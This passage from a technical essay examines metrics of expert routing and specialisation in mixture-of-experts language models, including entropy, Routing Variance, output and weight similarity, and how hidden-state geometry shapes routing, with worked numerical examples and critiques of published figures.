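With probabilities, the average variance across tokens cannot exceed the average variance across experts, because each token's probabilities add up to one. Raw scores have no such limit. If a router gives all four experts a raw score of 3 for one token and 1 for another, the variance across tokens is 1 and the variance across experts is 0. Softmax turns both sets of scores into four equal probabilities, so the router has no preference for any expert even though its raw scores vary across tokens.

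### Entropy and the effective number of experts

Other metrics summarise a single row. The simplest is the maximum probability, which ignores how the remaining probability is distributed. For example, it is 0.5 for both (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), although the probability is split between two experts in the first row and four in the second.

Normalised entropy takes the whole row into account, and runs from 0 for a single expert to 1 for an even spread. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, convert it into an effective number of experts, which is the number of equally likely experts that would have the same entropy. With H for normalised entropy, w for an expert's weight and K for the number of experts:

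H = −(1/log K) Σ w log w,  effective number = exp(H log K)

For the token with probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), H is 0.68 and the effective number is 2.56. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz calculate the effective number for each input and then average the results, which can give a higher figure than converting the average H. If one token uses a single expert and another uses four equally, the average effective number is 2.5, but the average H of 0.5 converts to 2.

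These metrics have the same values for the last three routers in the table, because every token has one probability of 0.7 and three of 0.1. A researcher can separate the second router from the last by averaging each expert's probability over all tokens and taking the entropy of the averages. This entropy is 0.68 for the router that always favours expert 1, and 1 for the router that favours a different expert each time. It is also 1 for the router with no preferences, so the entropy of each token's probabilities is still needed to distinguish those two.

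The effective number can be much larger than the number of experts that run. In the cosine-similarity paper, a model with an ordinary linear router has an average normalised entropy of 0.705, equivalent to about 50 equally likely experts out of 256, but it runs only four per token. Entropy also depends on how the model converts its raw scores. For the earlier toy token, entropy is about 0.7 after softmax, but 0.94 if the router uses a sigmoid and we divide the four results by their total.

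An average over a corpus also depends on the text. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) sorted 10,000 tokens of web text into six types and found high routing entropy for punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of". A corpus with more of these tokens would have a higher average even with the same router. The paper interprets the high entropy as a sign that such tokens are ambiguous and do not belong strongly to any one expert.

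Another possible cause is that several experts have the same function. The cosine-similarity paper traces a sentence about a film released "in December 1995" through one of its models and lists the top two experts for each token. For "in", the two experts have equal weights, and their most typical tokens are "in, on, during" and "in, within, during". Both are preposition experts, so the equal weights don't reflect any ambiguity about the type of word.

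### What "Routing Variance" measures

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, report a metric that they call Routing Variance. With p̄ⱼ for the probability of expert j averaged over all inputs, and N for the number of experts, their appendix defines it as:

Routing Variance = (1/N) Σⱼ (p̄ⱼ − 1/N)²

Routing Variance measures how unevenly the router uses the experts overall, and is different from both variances in the table. For the four routers, in order, it is 0, 0.0675, 0.0225 and 0. For any router whose probabilities add up to one, including these four, the variance across experts equals Routing Variance plus the variance across tokens. If the variance across experts stays the same, Routing Variance can therefore rise only if the variance across tokens falls.

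The formula for Routing Variance does not compare similar inputs or include time. The appendix, however, describes the metric as "inconsistency or fluctuation" in how the router distributes inputs, including which experts it picks for similar inputs or over time. By that description, a high value would mean an unstable router, but the router with the highest Routing Variance in the table, the second of the four, favors the same expert for every input.

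The training objective points in another direction. Guo and colleagues add a term to the loss that falls as variance rises:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ − s̄ⱼ)²

Here sᵢⱼ is the weight of expert j for token i after top-k selection, and s̄ⱼ is that expert's average weight over the batch. The term rewards variance across tokens. A high value would mean that each expert gets large weights for some tokens and small ones for others, which the paper describes as sharper discrimination. The paper's proof that this aim is compatible with load balancing uses another quantity, the variance among the non-zero weights of a single token, which is always zero when only one expert is active.

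A high value is therefore bad if it means fluctuation, good if it means discrimination, and a sign of poor load balancing under the printed formula. The cosine-similarity paper tests a standard balancing penalty equal to the printed formula times a constant, N³, and training with that penalty lowers the value. Guo and colleagues treat higher values as better and report values above 0.010 for their method.

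That number is hard to reconcile with the printed formula if the number covers DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the three models they tested. The model has 64 routed experts, six of them active for each token. After their training, the busiest expert had 3.52 times the average load, so it processed about 33% of tokens. For the other 67%, its probability was at most 1/7, since at least six experts scored as high or higher. No expert's average probability could then exceed about 0.43, which limits the formula's result to about 0.006. Variance across tokens could reach 0.010 in such a model, so the reported values were probably calculated in a way closer to the training objective than to the formula in the appendix.

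The comparison with other training methods doesn't resolve the matter. Guo and colleagues write that a model trained with only the load-balancing loss had a Routing Variance 0.0045 higher than one trained without any of the three extra losses. They then conclude that the model trained without the extra losses had more diverse routing.

### The same scores on different tokens

Even when clearly defined, variance across tokens doesn't show what the favoured tokens have in common. For example, an expert might have a probability of 0.7 for each of four legal tokens and 0.1 for each of four recipe tokens, giving a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.09. If two legal tokens and two recipe tokens had the 0.7 probabilities instead, the mean and variance would be the same, because they depend only on the list of values. But if the expert runs when its probability is 0.7, its purity would fall from 1 to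 0.5.

The argument also applies to the other metrics. Shuffling whole rows of the grid, so that each token receives another token's complete set of scores, does not change Routing Variance or the averages of entropy, effective number, maximum probability and both variances. A router that assigned tokens to four experts by an arbitrary but balanced rule, always giving the chosen expert a probability of 1, would have a variance across tokens of 0.1875, the highest possible value.

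The router's confidence is high for both "film" and "positive" in the film sentence, but only the expert for "film" has an obvious theme that helps explain the choice. The router sends "film" to an expert that also handles "movie", with a weight of 0.95 out of the total for the top two experts. It sends "positive", with a weight of 0.81, to an expert whose most typical tokens are "is", "Bell" and "Mah".

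### The same choices with larger scores

The other limit is that score variance depends on the size of the raw scores, often called logits. Doubling every logit leaves their order unchanged, so top-k routing picks the same experts, but softmax makes the probabilities more unequal.

| Logits | Probabilities | Variance across experts | Normalised entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.475, and 0.175 three times | 0.017 | 0.91 | 3.6 |
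| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.711, and 0.096 three times | 0.071 | 0.66 | 2.5 |

Variance across experts is more than four times as high in the second row, but expert 1 is the top choice in both rows. If the layer runs only the top expert and rescales the chosen weights to add up to 1, expert 1 has a weight of 1 before and after the doubling, so the layer's output doesn't change.

In other designs, doubling the logits does affect the output. If a layer with one active expert uses the probabilities without rescaling them, its output becomes about 1.5 times as large (0.711/0.475). With several active experts, the output changes even if the probabilities are rescaled. In the toy layer with two active experts, doubling the logits changes the rescaled weights from 0.731 and 0.269 to 0.881 and 0.119. The same two experts run, but expert 1 contributes a larger part of the output.

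The size of the logits also complicates comparisons between real models. In the cosine-similarity paper, the router multiplies each cosine by a learned temperature, which settled at about 9.7, so its logits lie roughly between −9.7 and 9.7. A linear router has no such limit. With the same training recipe, average normalised entropy was 0.865 for the cosine router and 0.705 for the linear one.

The linear router had much lower entropy than the cosine router, but there was no clear difference in how coherent their experts were. Normalised mutual information, which measures how closely tokens and experts correspond on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.512 for the linear router and 0.515 for the cosine router. Three language models also rated lists of each expert's most characteristic tokens for coherence on a scale from 1 to 10. Their average ratings were only 0.12 to 0.18 points higher for the cosine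 router, and the differences were not statistically significant. These results suggest that lower entropy does not imply more coherent experts, though they come from only one pair of small models.

In *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use "router-induced variance" to measure how much the router's choice of experts affects a layer's output, which the spread of scores does not determine. For each token, they draw 256 sets of experts at random according to the router's probabilities, calculate the layer's output for each set, and divide the variance of the outputs by the squared length of their average.

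Suppose two experts are equally likely, only one runs, and their outputs are (1, 3) and (2, −1). The average output is (1.5, 1), and the router-induced variance is 4.25/3.25, or 1.31. If a shared expert adds (10, 10) to either output, the variance drops to 0.017, even though the router scores are the same. In Li and colleagues' matched models, adding shared experts lowered the measure by roughly a factor of ten.

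### Detecting a router that has failed

The score metrics are more useful for finding two kinds of failure. If normalised entropy is close to 1 for nearly every token and both variances are close to 0, the router no longer distinguishes between experts. If variance across experts is high but variance across tokens is close to 0, the router favours the same experts whatever the input, and Routing Variance as printed will also be high. Neither diagnosis requires domain labels or a description of any expert.

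A router can give most of the weight to one expert for each token and still use all its experts across tokens, so low entropy alone is not enough to diagnose the second failure. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz therefore also counted how often each expert had the highest weight. In their most extreme run, which used a router with seven experts, the effective number of experts averaged 1.53. One of two experts had the highest weight for 99.1% of the inputs, and three experts never had it.

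Counting how often each expert is chosen also reveals uneven expert use that can be missed by looking only at the scores. If every token has the probabilities (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24) and only the highest-scoring expert runs, expert 1 processes every token, yet normalised entropy is nearly 1 and Routing Variance is only 0.00005.

Any alarm threshold for variance must account for the number of experts, N. The highest possible value of either variance, averaged over the layer, is (N − 1)/N², which is 0.1875 for four experts, 0.015 for 64 and 0.004 for 256. A variance of 0.01 is therefore close to the minimum with four experts, fairly high with 64 and impossible with 256.

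## Metrics of expert output similarity

Researchers generally treat similar outputs from different experts as a sign of redundancy, and dissimilar outputs as a sign that the experts do different things. Guo and colleagues, for example, penalise similar outputs during training and judge the result partly by a score called Expert Overlap.

### Pairwise Expert Similarity

Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, propose Pairwise Expert Similarity (PES) as a cheaper way to detect redundancy than removing experts one group at a time. For each token, they run every expert in the layer, including those the router did not choose, and calculate the cosine between each pair of outputs. They average the cosines over all pairs, and then over a batch of tokens. With fᵢ(x) for the output of expert i, N for the number of experts and |B| for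 the number of tokens in the batch:

PES = (1/|B|) Σ over tokens x of [2/(N(N − 1)) × Σ over pairs i < j of cos(fᵢ(x), fⱼ(x))]

In the toy layer from the first section, experts 1 and 2 returned (1, 3) and (2, −1). Suppose experts 3 and 4, which the model did not run, would have returned (2, 6) and (−1, 0).

| Pair | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | −0.14 | 1 | −0.32 | −0.14 | −0.89 | −0.32 |

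The average for this token is −0.13. Experts 1 and 3 point in exactly the same direction, but you can't see this from the average because the negative cosines cancel the positive one.

Omi and colleagues trained models of two sizes, with 32 experts per layer and four active. They trained one version of each with the standard load-balancing penalty and another with their own method, SimBal, which pushes the rows of the router's weight matrix towards being orthogonal so that similar tokens get similar scores. They measured PES on 4 million tokens.

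| Model | Balancing method | PES | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 627 million parameters | Standard penalty | 0.0255 | 14.09 |
| 627 million parameters | SimBal | 0.0044 | 13.69 |
| 3.14 billion parameters | Standard penalty | 0.0241 | 8.52 |
| 3.14 billion parameters | SimBal | 0.0028 | 8.30 |

The paper concludes that the standard load-balancing penalty makes experts redundant because it pushes the router towards equal use of all experts while the hidden states are still changing quickly. Similar tokens then go to different experts, which learn the same things. Most of the redundancy appeared early in training, which fits this explanation.

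The PES values in the table come from the layer with the lowest PES in each model. Omi and colleagues chose the minimum because the standard penalty often produced a spike in a single layer, but the table therefore leaves out the most redundant layers.

Even the higher values are small. If every pair of experts had a cosine of 0.0255, the angle between any two would be 88.5 degrees. But the average can be small even when every expert has a duplicate. If the 32 experts were 16 identical pairs, with each pair at right angles to all the others, 16 of the 496 cosines would be 1 and the rest would be 0, so PES would be 0.032.

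PES is also close to 0 before training, because experts with independent random weights produce nearly orthogonal outputs. A low value therefore doesn't show that experts have specialised, or that anyone could describe what they do. Two experts whose outputs have a cosine similarity of 0 could each respond to a dozen unrelated concepts.

It is also unclear whether lower PES made the SimBal models better. When Omi and colleagues balanced the smaller model only by adjusting a bias, as described in the first section, its perplexity was 13.71, almost as low as with SimBal. Most of the improvement may therefore come from dropping the standard penalty.

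In *Meta Expert*, Hua, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained models in which some experts belong to one layer and others serve every layer. Activating more of the single-layer experts for each token reduced redundancy as they measured it but made the models' predictions worse.

### The effect of a shared component

Suppose two experts return (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) for the same token. The cosine similarity of these outputs is 100/101, or about 0.99. Removing the first coordinate, which they share, leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.

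The value of 0.99 better describes how much of the experts' work is duplicated, because both use some of their parameters to produce the same large component. The value of 0 is more informative about what the router's choice changes. When the weights of the chosen experts add up to 1, the first coordinate of the layer's output is 10 whichever of the two runs, and the choice affects only the other coordinates. In a model that doesn't rescale the router's probabilities, the choice can also change the size of the shared component. An expert with a weight of 0.3 would contribute 3 to the first coordinate, and one with a weight of 0.6 would contribute 6.

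Adding a shared expert can change the cosine similarity between the routed experts' outputs without changing what the layer computes. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) models the function a layer has to learn as a common part plus a separate remainder for each region of the input. A shared expert can take over the common part, as Dai and colleagues intended, and leave only the remainders to the routed experts. For example, if two routed experts return (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), a shared expert could return (10, 0, 0) and leave them to return (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the routed experts' weights add up to 1, the layer's output stays the same, but the cosine between the routed experts' outputs falls from 0.99 to 0.

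In a real model, the component that the experts share is not known in advance, so the obvious estimate is the average output of all the experts for that token. If two experts output (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), the average is (10, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1. The subtraction forces this result because the remainders must add up to zero. For 32 experts with remainders of equal length, the average cosine between pairs would always be −1/31, or about −0.03, whatever the experts had learned.

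Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) instead subtracts each expert's average output over all inputs, then measures how similar the expert's outputs for different inputs are to one another. Two experts have a high CKA if these patterns of similarity match. *Diversifying the Expert Knowledge for Task-Agnostic Pruning in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) applies CKA to Mixtral, using 32 samples of web text, and finds values above 0.7 among experts 2 to 5 in the first layer. The paper infers that removing one of these experts would probably do little harm.

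Two experts with a high CKA are not necessarily interchangeable. If one expert returns (1, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0) for three tokens and another returns (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 4), their CKA is 1 although their cosine similarity is 0 for every token. Both experts distinguish the tokens in the same way, but their outputs point in different directions, and later layers may depend on the direction.

### Redundancy among groups of experts

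Pairwise comparisons can miss redundancy among three or more experts. The vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) are 120 degrees apart, so their average pairwise cosine is −0.5, the lowest possible for three vectors. Yet each is the negative of the sum of the other two, so the three span only two dimensions.

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, measure this kind of overlap by averaging each expert's output over a sample of text and estimating how many independent directions the averages span. One estimate, the entropy effective rank, applies the effective-number formula from the previous section to the strengths of the directions. Another, the stable rank, divides the sum of the squared strengths by the largest squared strength. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 64 experts per layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 128, neither estimate exceeded about 65%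 of the number of experts in any layer.

Part of this gap would appear even without redundancy. For 128 random vectors with 2,048 entries each, the size of Qwen3's hidden states, the stable rank would be about 82, or 64% of the number of vectors. The entropy effective rank would be much closer to 128, so a low entropy effective rank is better evidence of redundancy. Both measures also depend on components that the vectors share. In the earlier example, the stable rank of (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) is 1.005, but it rises to 2 when the first coordinate, which they share, is removed.

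### Similarity of weights

Comparing experts' weights requires no input text. The usual method turns each expert's weight matrix into a list of numbers and takes the cosine between the lists. The result depends on the order of the hidden units, even though this order doesn't affect what the expert computes. If one expert has two hidden units with input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has the same units in reverse order, the lists are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Their cosine is 0, although the two experts compute the same thing.

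Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, tested whether differences in neuron order explained the low similarities between experts in real models. In DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, the cosine similarities between experts' weights were close to 0, and reordering the neurons to find the best match raised them only to around 0.01. In Mixtral, most were between 0.2 and 0.4, and reordering hardly changed them. Mixtral's experts were more similar, at about 0.6, to the corresponding networks in Mistral 7B, a dense model from the same developer. Lo and colleagues therefore conjecture that Mixtral's experts started as copies of those networks, as Muennighoff and colleagues also suspected.

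*Diversifying the Mixture-of-Experts Representation for Language Models with Orthogonal Optimizer* (2023) describes experts copied from BERT, an early language model, in which more than 99% of the parameters still differed by less than 0.001 after further training. This is weak evidence that the experts' outputs were similar, because many small differences in the weights can add up to a large difference in output.

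Two experts can have weights at right angles and still produce similar outputs. Suppose one expert returns its input unchanged and another reverses the sign of the second number. Their weight matrices, written as lists, are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, −1), with a cosine of 0. But for the input (3, 1) they return (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. If the first number is much larger in magnitude than the second in most inputs, the outputs will usually be similar.

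In *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, Kim (2026) gives a general version of this argument and measures the similarity of expert weights and of expert outputs in a small model with eight experts per layer and two active. Kim averages squared cosines so that negative and positive values cannot cancel. The average was 0.0005 for weights and 0.57 for the outputs of experts that ran together. Across seven models trained with different strengths of a penalty on weight similarity, the two averages had a correlation of −0.29. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.86 to 0.59, so the experiment can't rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

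The roughly thousandfold gap between 0.0005 and 0.57 is also less striking than it looks, because both averages are several hundred times their chance levels. The expected squared cosine of two random vectors is 1 divided by the number of entries, which is about one in a million for these weight matrices and 1/512 for the outputs.

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares the similarity of experts' weights with the level expected by chance. It takes the 128 strongest of 2,048 directions in each expert's weights and measures how much two experts' sets overlap. Random sets would have an overlap of 128/2,048, or 0.0625. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average overlap was 0.092 for input directions and 0.085 for output directions, so the experts are only slightly more alike than random ones.

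Pairs of experts that tend to run for the same tokens do not have much more similar weights than other pairs. *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026) measured the correlation between co-activation and weight similarity in four layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. It was between 0.08 and 0.21 for the matrix that controls which hidden units are active, and about 0 for the other two matrices.

### Depth and output size

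Lo and colleagues also compared the experts' outputs. They ran each model normally, saved the hidden states that entered each layer, and fed these states back into the layer with all the experts switched on. Their inputs were a few words from a survey article and about 1,100 tokens from Wikipedia. For Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, they repeated the analysis on larger samples, including maths and code.

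In both models, outputs became less similar in deeper layers and then much more similar at the end. Many of Mixtral's cosine similarities exceeded 0.8 in its last two layers. Grok's experts produced similar outputs throughout, although their weights had almost no similarity. Lo and colleagues conclude that weight similarity is partly equivalent to average output similarity, but Grok is a clear exception. Their 2025 version adds a larger Mixtral model, whose weights also become less similar in deeper layers.

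The size of the averages is uncertain. For the longer text, Lo and colleagues converted the cosines to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(cosine)/π, which is 0.5 for a right angle. They describe averages near 0 for DeepSeekMoE, but on this scale nearly every pair of expert outputs would have to point in opposite directions, which is impossible with 64 experts. The trend with depth does not depend on the scale.

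They suggested giving deep layers more experts and the last layer fewer, and tested the idea with six 24-layer models. One used experts in every layer, and the others each had an ordinary feed-forward network in one layer. The average benchmark score fell from 39.8 for the full model to 39.4 with the ordinary network in layer 1 and 38.0 with it in layer 18. With it in layer 24, the score was 38.9, which fits the idea that experts matter less at the end. Perplexity fits less well, because it rose almost as much with the ordinary network in layer 24 as in layer 18, from 8.51 for the full model to 8.58 and 8.59 respectively.

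Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so Lo and colleagues measured length separately. In Mixtral, the two experts the router chose usually had the longest outputs of the eight, and the expert with the longest output most often had the highest score. The pattern was weaker in DeepSeekMoE, where experts with the longest outputs tended to get the highest scores, but those with the shortest outputs also got high scores more often than low ones. In Grok, experts with longer outputs tended to get lower scores. The paper's summary that routers usually select experts with larger outputs therefore applies mainly to Mixtral.

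In Mixtral, experts that the router does not select usually have shorter output vectors, but PES gives their directions as much weight as those of the selected experts.

### Experts on tokens they would not receive

Most of the comparisons in PES include at least one output that the model would not compute in normal use. With four of 32 experts active, only six of the 496 pairs run together for any token, and in 76% of pairs neither expert runs. Training does not directly push an expert to produce useful outputs for tokens that the router sends elsewhere, so two experts may look different because one of them is processing unfamiliar input.

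The average over all pairs may also understate the similarity of experts that run on the same token. Lo and colleagues found that the chosen experts often had more similar outputs than the others in Mixtral, and occasionally did in DeepSeekMoE. Restricting the metric to chosen experts, as Kim does, avoids this problem but requires at least two active experts per token.

*UniPool* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether experts are interchangeable. It replaces the router's choices with random ones in one layer at a time, across the deeper half of a model, and averages the accuracy on a set of tasks. Accuracy fell from 67.9% to 66.3% in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 54.2% to 53.0% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 73.0% to 72.1% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper concludes that the experts within a deep layer differ only weakly. However, the hidden state already includes the outputs of earlier layers, and later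 layers can compensate for an error, so accuracy could remain high even if the randomly chosen experts produced very different outputs from those of the experts the router would have chosen.

### One expert compared with six

The content of the hidden state also complicates a comparison in *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeekMoE runs six of 64 routed experts for each token, and *MoE Lens* compares the output of the highest-weighted expert with the combined output of all six. Their cosine similarity was as high as 0.95 in some layers, and the two vectors decoded to nearly identical next-token predictions.

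They did not compare the experts' outputs alone. With u for the hidden state just before the experts act, r for router weights and E for expert outputs, they compared these two vectors:

H₁ = u + r₁E₁(x),  H₆ = u + Σ rᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the six active experts

H₁ and H₆ both contain u, which can dominate their cosine. Suppose u is (10, 0, 0), the top expert adds (0, 3, 0) and the other five together add (0, 0, 3). Then H₁ is (10, 3, 0) and H₆ is (10, 3, 3), with a cosine of 0.96. Without u, the cosine between the top expert's contribution and that of all six is 0.71. If no expert ran, u alone would still have a cosine of 0.92 with H₆. A value of 0.95 is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding value for u alone.

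A high cosine would be ambiguous even without u. The other five experts could be adding very little, so that the top expert produces most of the output, or they could be adding a lot in the same direction as the top expert, which would make the six redundant. Chaudhari and colleagues favour the first explanation and describe the result as a high degree of specialisation, but distinguishing the two would require the lengths of the contributions.

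Their perplexity test is stronger evidence because it measures the model's predictions. Running one routed expert instead of six raised perplexity by only about 5% across three domains. The plot uses the logarithm of perplexity, and if the 5% refers to the logarithm, a perplexity of 10 would rise to about 11.2. The test doesn't show how much the single expert contributes, because that would require a comparison with running no routed experts, or one chosen at random. The result also may not hold for every layer of other models. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) finds that removing most of the active experts from a single OLMoE layer does little harm if the layer is early or in the middle, but much more if it is the last.

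## Why routing follows the geometry of hidden states

An ordinary router computes its scores from the hidden state alone, so any pattern in the scores must come from the hidden states. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick use this fact in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* to argue that specialisation comes from how a model arranges its hidden states and not from the routing architecture. They conclude that understanding specialisation is at least as hard as understanding the hidden states themselves.

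### Similar states get similar scores

Their first proposition limits how far apart the raw scores of two tokens can be. With hᵢ and hⱼ for the hidden states of the tokens and P for the router matrix, it reads:

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ × ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The bars around a vector stand for its length. Π keeps the part of a vector that lies along the r strongest directions in a sample of hidden states, and I − Π keeps the rest, which lies along the weaker directions. ‖PΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector that lies along the strong directions. The difference between two tokens' scores is at most ‖PΠ‖ times the difference between their states along the strong directions, plus the router's contribution from the weak directions. The proof splits the difference between the states into these two parts and applies the router to each. The bound follows because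 the length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths.

Suppose a layer has two experts, with router rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). This router never makes a vector longer, so its stretch factor is at most 1.

| Hidden state | Raw scores | Distance from the first state | Distance from the first scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (2.1, 1, 0) | (2.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (2, 1, 5) | (2, 1) | 5 | 0 |

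The second state is close to the first, so its scores must be close too. The third state is far from the first but gets exactly the same scores, because both router rows give the third number zero weight. The proposition allows this, since it sets only an upper limit on how much the scores can differ.

Wang and colleagues checked the proposition on 16 passages of web text, comparing every pair of tokens at the middle layer of five models. The pairs formed a triangle when plotted by the distance between their states and the distance between their scores. Nearby states had similar scores in every model, while distant states had scores that ranged from similar to very different.

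The pattern was much the same for whole passages, 100 from the web and 100 about mathematics. The more similar the average hidden states of two passages were, the more similarly the passages used the experts. Pairs with one passage from each collection tended to have less similar states than pairs from the same collection. A simple explanation for much of the domain specialisation in earlier sections is therefore that text from different domains has different hidden states.

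The limit is correct but loose. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, keeping 1,200 of the 2,048 directions preserved almost all of the distance between states, yet the actual differences in scores were far below the limit. The proposition therefore explains why similar tokens get similar scores, but it doesn't predict how much the scores of dissimilar tokens will differ.

### Is similarity "necessary and sufficient"?

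The paper's abstract goes further and calls hidden-state similarity "necessary and sufficient" to explain similarity in expert usage. If "similarity" means overall distance, it isn't necessary, because the triangle includes many pairs of distant states with similar scores. Wang and colleagues themselves write that tokens with different hidden states can activate similar experts.

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) split each hidden state into a part that determines the router's raw scores and a part at right angles to it that has no effect on them. In the example, (2, 1, 5) splits into (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 5). Two states get identical raw scores exactly when the parts that determine the scores are identical.

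Some differences between hidden states change the router's scores without affecting its choice of experts. The states (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 0) get scores of (2, 1) and (5, 4), but softmax turns both into 0.73 and 0.27 because adding the same number to every score doesn't change its output. In a layer with N experts, at most N − 1 directions of the hidden state can therefore affect the router's preferences. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that is at most 127 of 2,048 directions.

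The directions that the router reads aren't simply the strongest ones in the hidden states. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, tried to recover the experts chosen by a version of OLMoE from 63 directions of the hidden state. They recovered 99.8% of the chosen experts using the directions that the router reads, and 66.9% using the strongest directions. In a small Phi model, using 15 directions, the figures were 98.9% and 40.5%. Two tokens can therefore score as close on a general measure of hidden-state similarity and still differ in the directions that matter for routing.

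Ye and colleagues found, however, that routers put more weight on the entries of the hidden state that are usually large. They could predict the top expert 38% to 78% of the time from the largest 2% of entries, compared with 1% to 4% from random sets of the same size.

They also predicted the top expert from the unreadable part with about 67% accuracy, although that part cannot influence the current layer's choice. The prediction works because the two parts carry related information. For any metric that correlates routing with a label, such as a domain or part of speech, even a strong correlation therefore doesn't show that the router reads that property.

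### Near ties

Similarity isn't quite sufficient either, because states with similar scores can still go to different experts. If the example layer runs one expert, it sends (1.01, 1, 0) to expert 1 and (1, 1.01, 0) to expert 2, although the two states are only 0.014 apart.

Labzin and colleagues show that the same k experts run if every score changes by less than half the gap between the k-th highest score and the next one. With k = 1, the gap for the state (2, 1, 0) is 1, so the same expert runs if every change is below 0.5. For (1.01, 1, 0), the gap is 0.01, so the guarantee holds only for changes below 0.005.

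The gap is usually small in real models. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports median gaps of 0.047 to 0.078 in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 62% to 79% of routing decisions within 0.1. At a gap of 0.1, the lowest-ranked selected expert has a probability only about 11% higher than the highest-ranked unselected one.

Even running the same model on different software can change such routing decisions. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two engines running a model with 24 layers and four active experts. The engines selected different sets of experts in an average of 3.69 layers per token and agreed in all 24 layers for only 8.0% of tokens.

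The expert with the highest score is more stable than those near the cut-off. Wang and colleagues kept only the strongest 1,200 of 2,048 directions in the hidden states of 50,000 tokens of mathematical text. The top expert mostly stayed the same, but for more than 40% of tokens a different expert took sixth place. In some of these cases, the selected experts may only have swapped places. Still, directions that hardly affect the distance between two states can affect which experts rank near the cut-off.

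Near ties in router scores matter most for metrics that count exact matches, such as the overlap score and router saturation. If the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts swap places, the overlap between two otherwise identical selections of eight falls from 1 to 0.875, even if the router scored the two experts almost equally.

### Do the hidden states come first?

A different router can divide the same hidden states differently, so the proposition also doesn't establish that specialisation is a property of the hidden states alone. If the rows in the example were (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), the router would send (2, 1, 0) to expert 2 and (2, 1, 5) to expert 1. The original router sends both to expert 1.

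During training, the router, the experts and the hidden states also adapt to one another. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) report in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* that the router's weights for each expert are geometrically coupled to that expert's own weights. This suggests that the router learns something about the experts as well as about the text.

*Self-Routing* (2026) describes a model that has no learned router and uses certain entries of the hidden state directly as the experts' scores. The experts still received characteristic sets of tokens, such as punctuation or numbers. This partly supports Wang and colleagues, because the hidden states were enough to produce specialisation. But the designated entries separated the experts' tokens more clearly than randomly chosen entries did, so the model had learned to put the relevant information where the routing rule would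 use it. The routing rule therefore helps to shape the hidden states that determine each token's routing.

### Load balancing and what tokens share

Wang and colleagues' second proposition concerns the component that all tokens have in common. They write each hidden state as hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is the same for every token and the ξᵢ average out to zero. They then consider a simplified load-balancing penalty, which is the squared distance between the experts' average probabilities and equal shares:

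L = ‖(1/N) Σᵢ softmax(Phᵢ) − 1/E‖²

Here N is the number of tokens and E the number of experts. According to the proposition, a router that nearly minimises this penalty must give μ about the same score for every expert. The shared component then has no effect on routing, for the same reason that (2, 1) and (5, 4) give the same probabilities.

The proof assumes that all raw scores are small. Softmax is then almost linear, and each expert's probability is about 1/E plus 1/E times the amount by which its score exceeds the average score. Averaging over tokens cancels the contributions of the ξᵢ and leaves only that of μ. The penalty can be close to zero only if μ contributes nearly the same amount to every expert's score.

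For example, let μ be (0.2, 0, 0) and let two tokens add (0, 0.1, 0) and (0, −0.1, 0) to it. With the original router rows, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the tokens' scores are (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.1). Expert 1 has the higher score for both tokens, with an average probability of 0.55. Changing the second row to (1, 1, 0) gives scores of (0.2, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.1). Each expert then has the higher score for one token and an average probability of 0.5, because μ now adds 0.2 to both scores.

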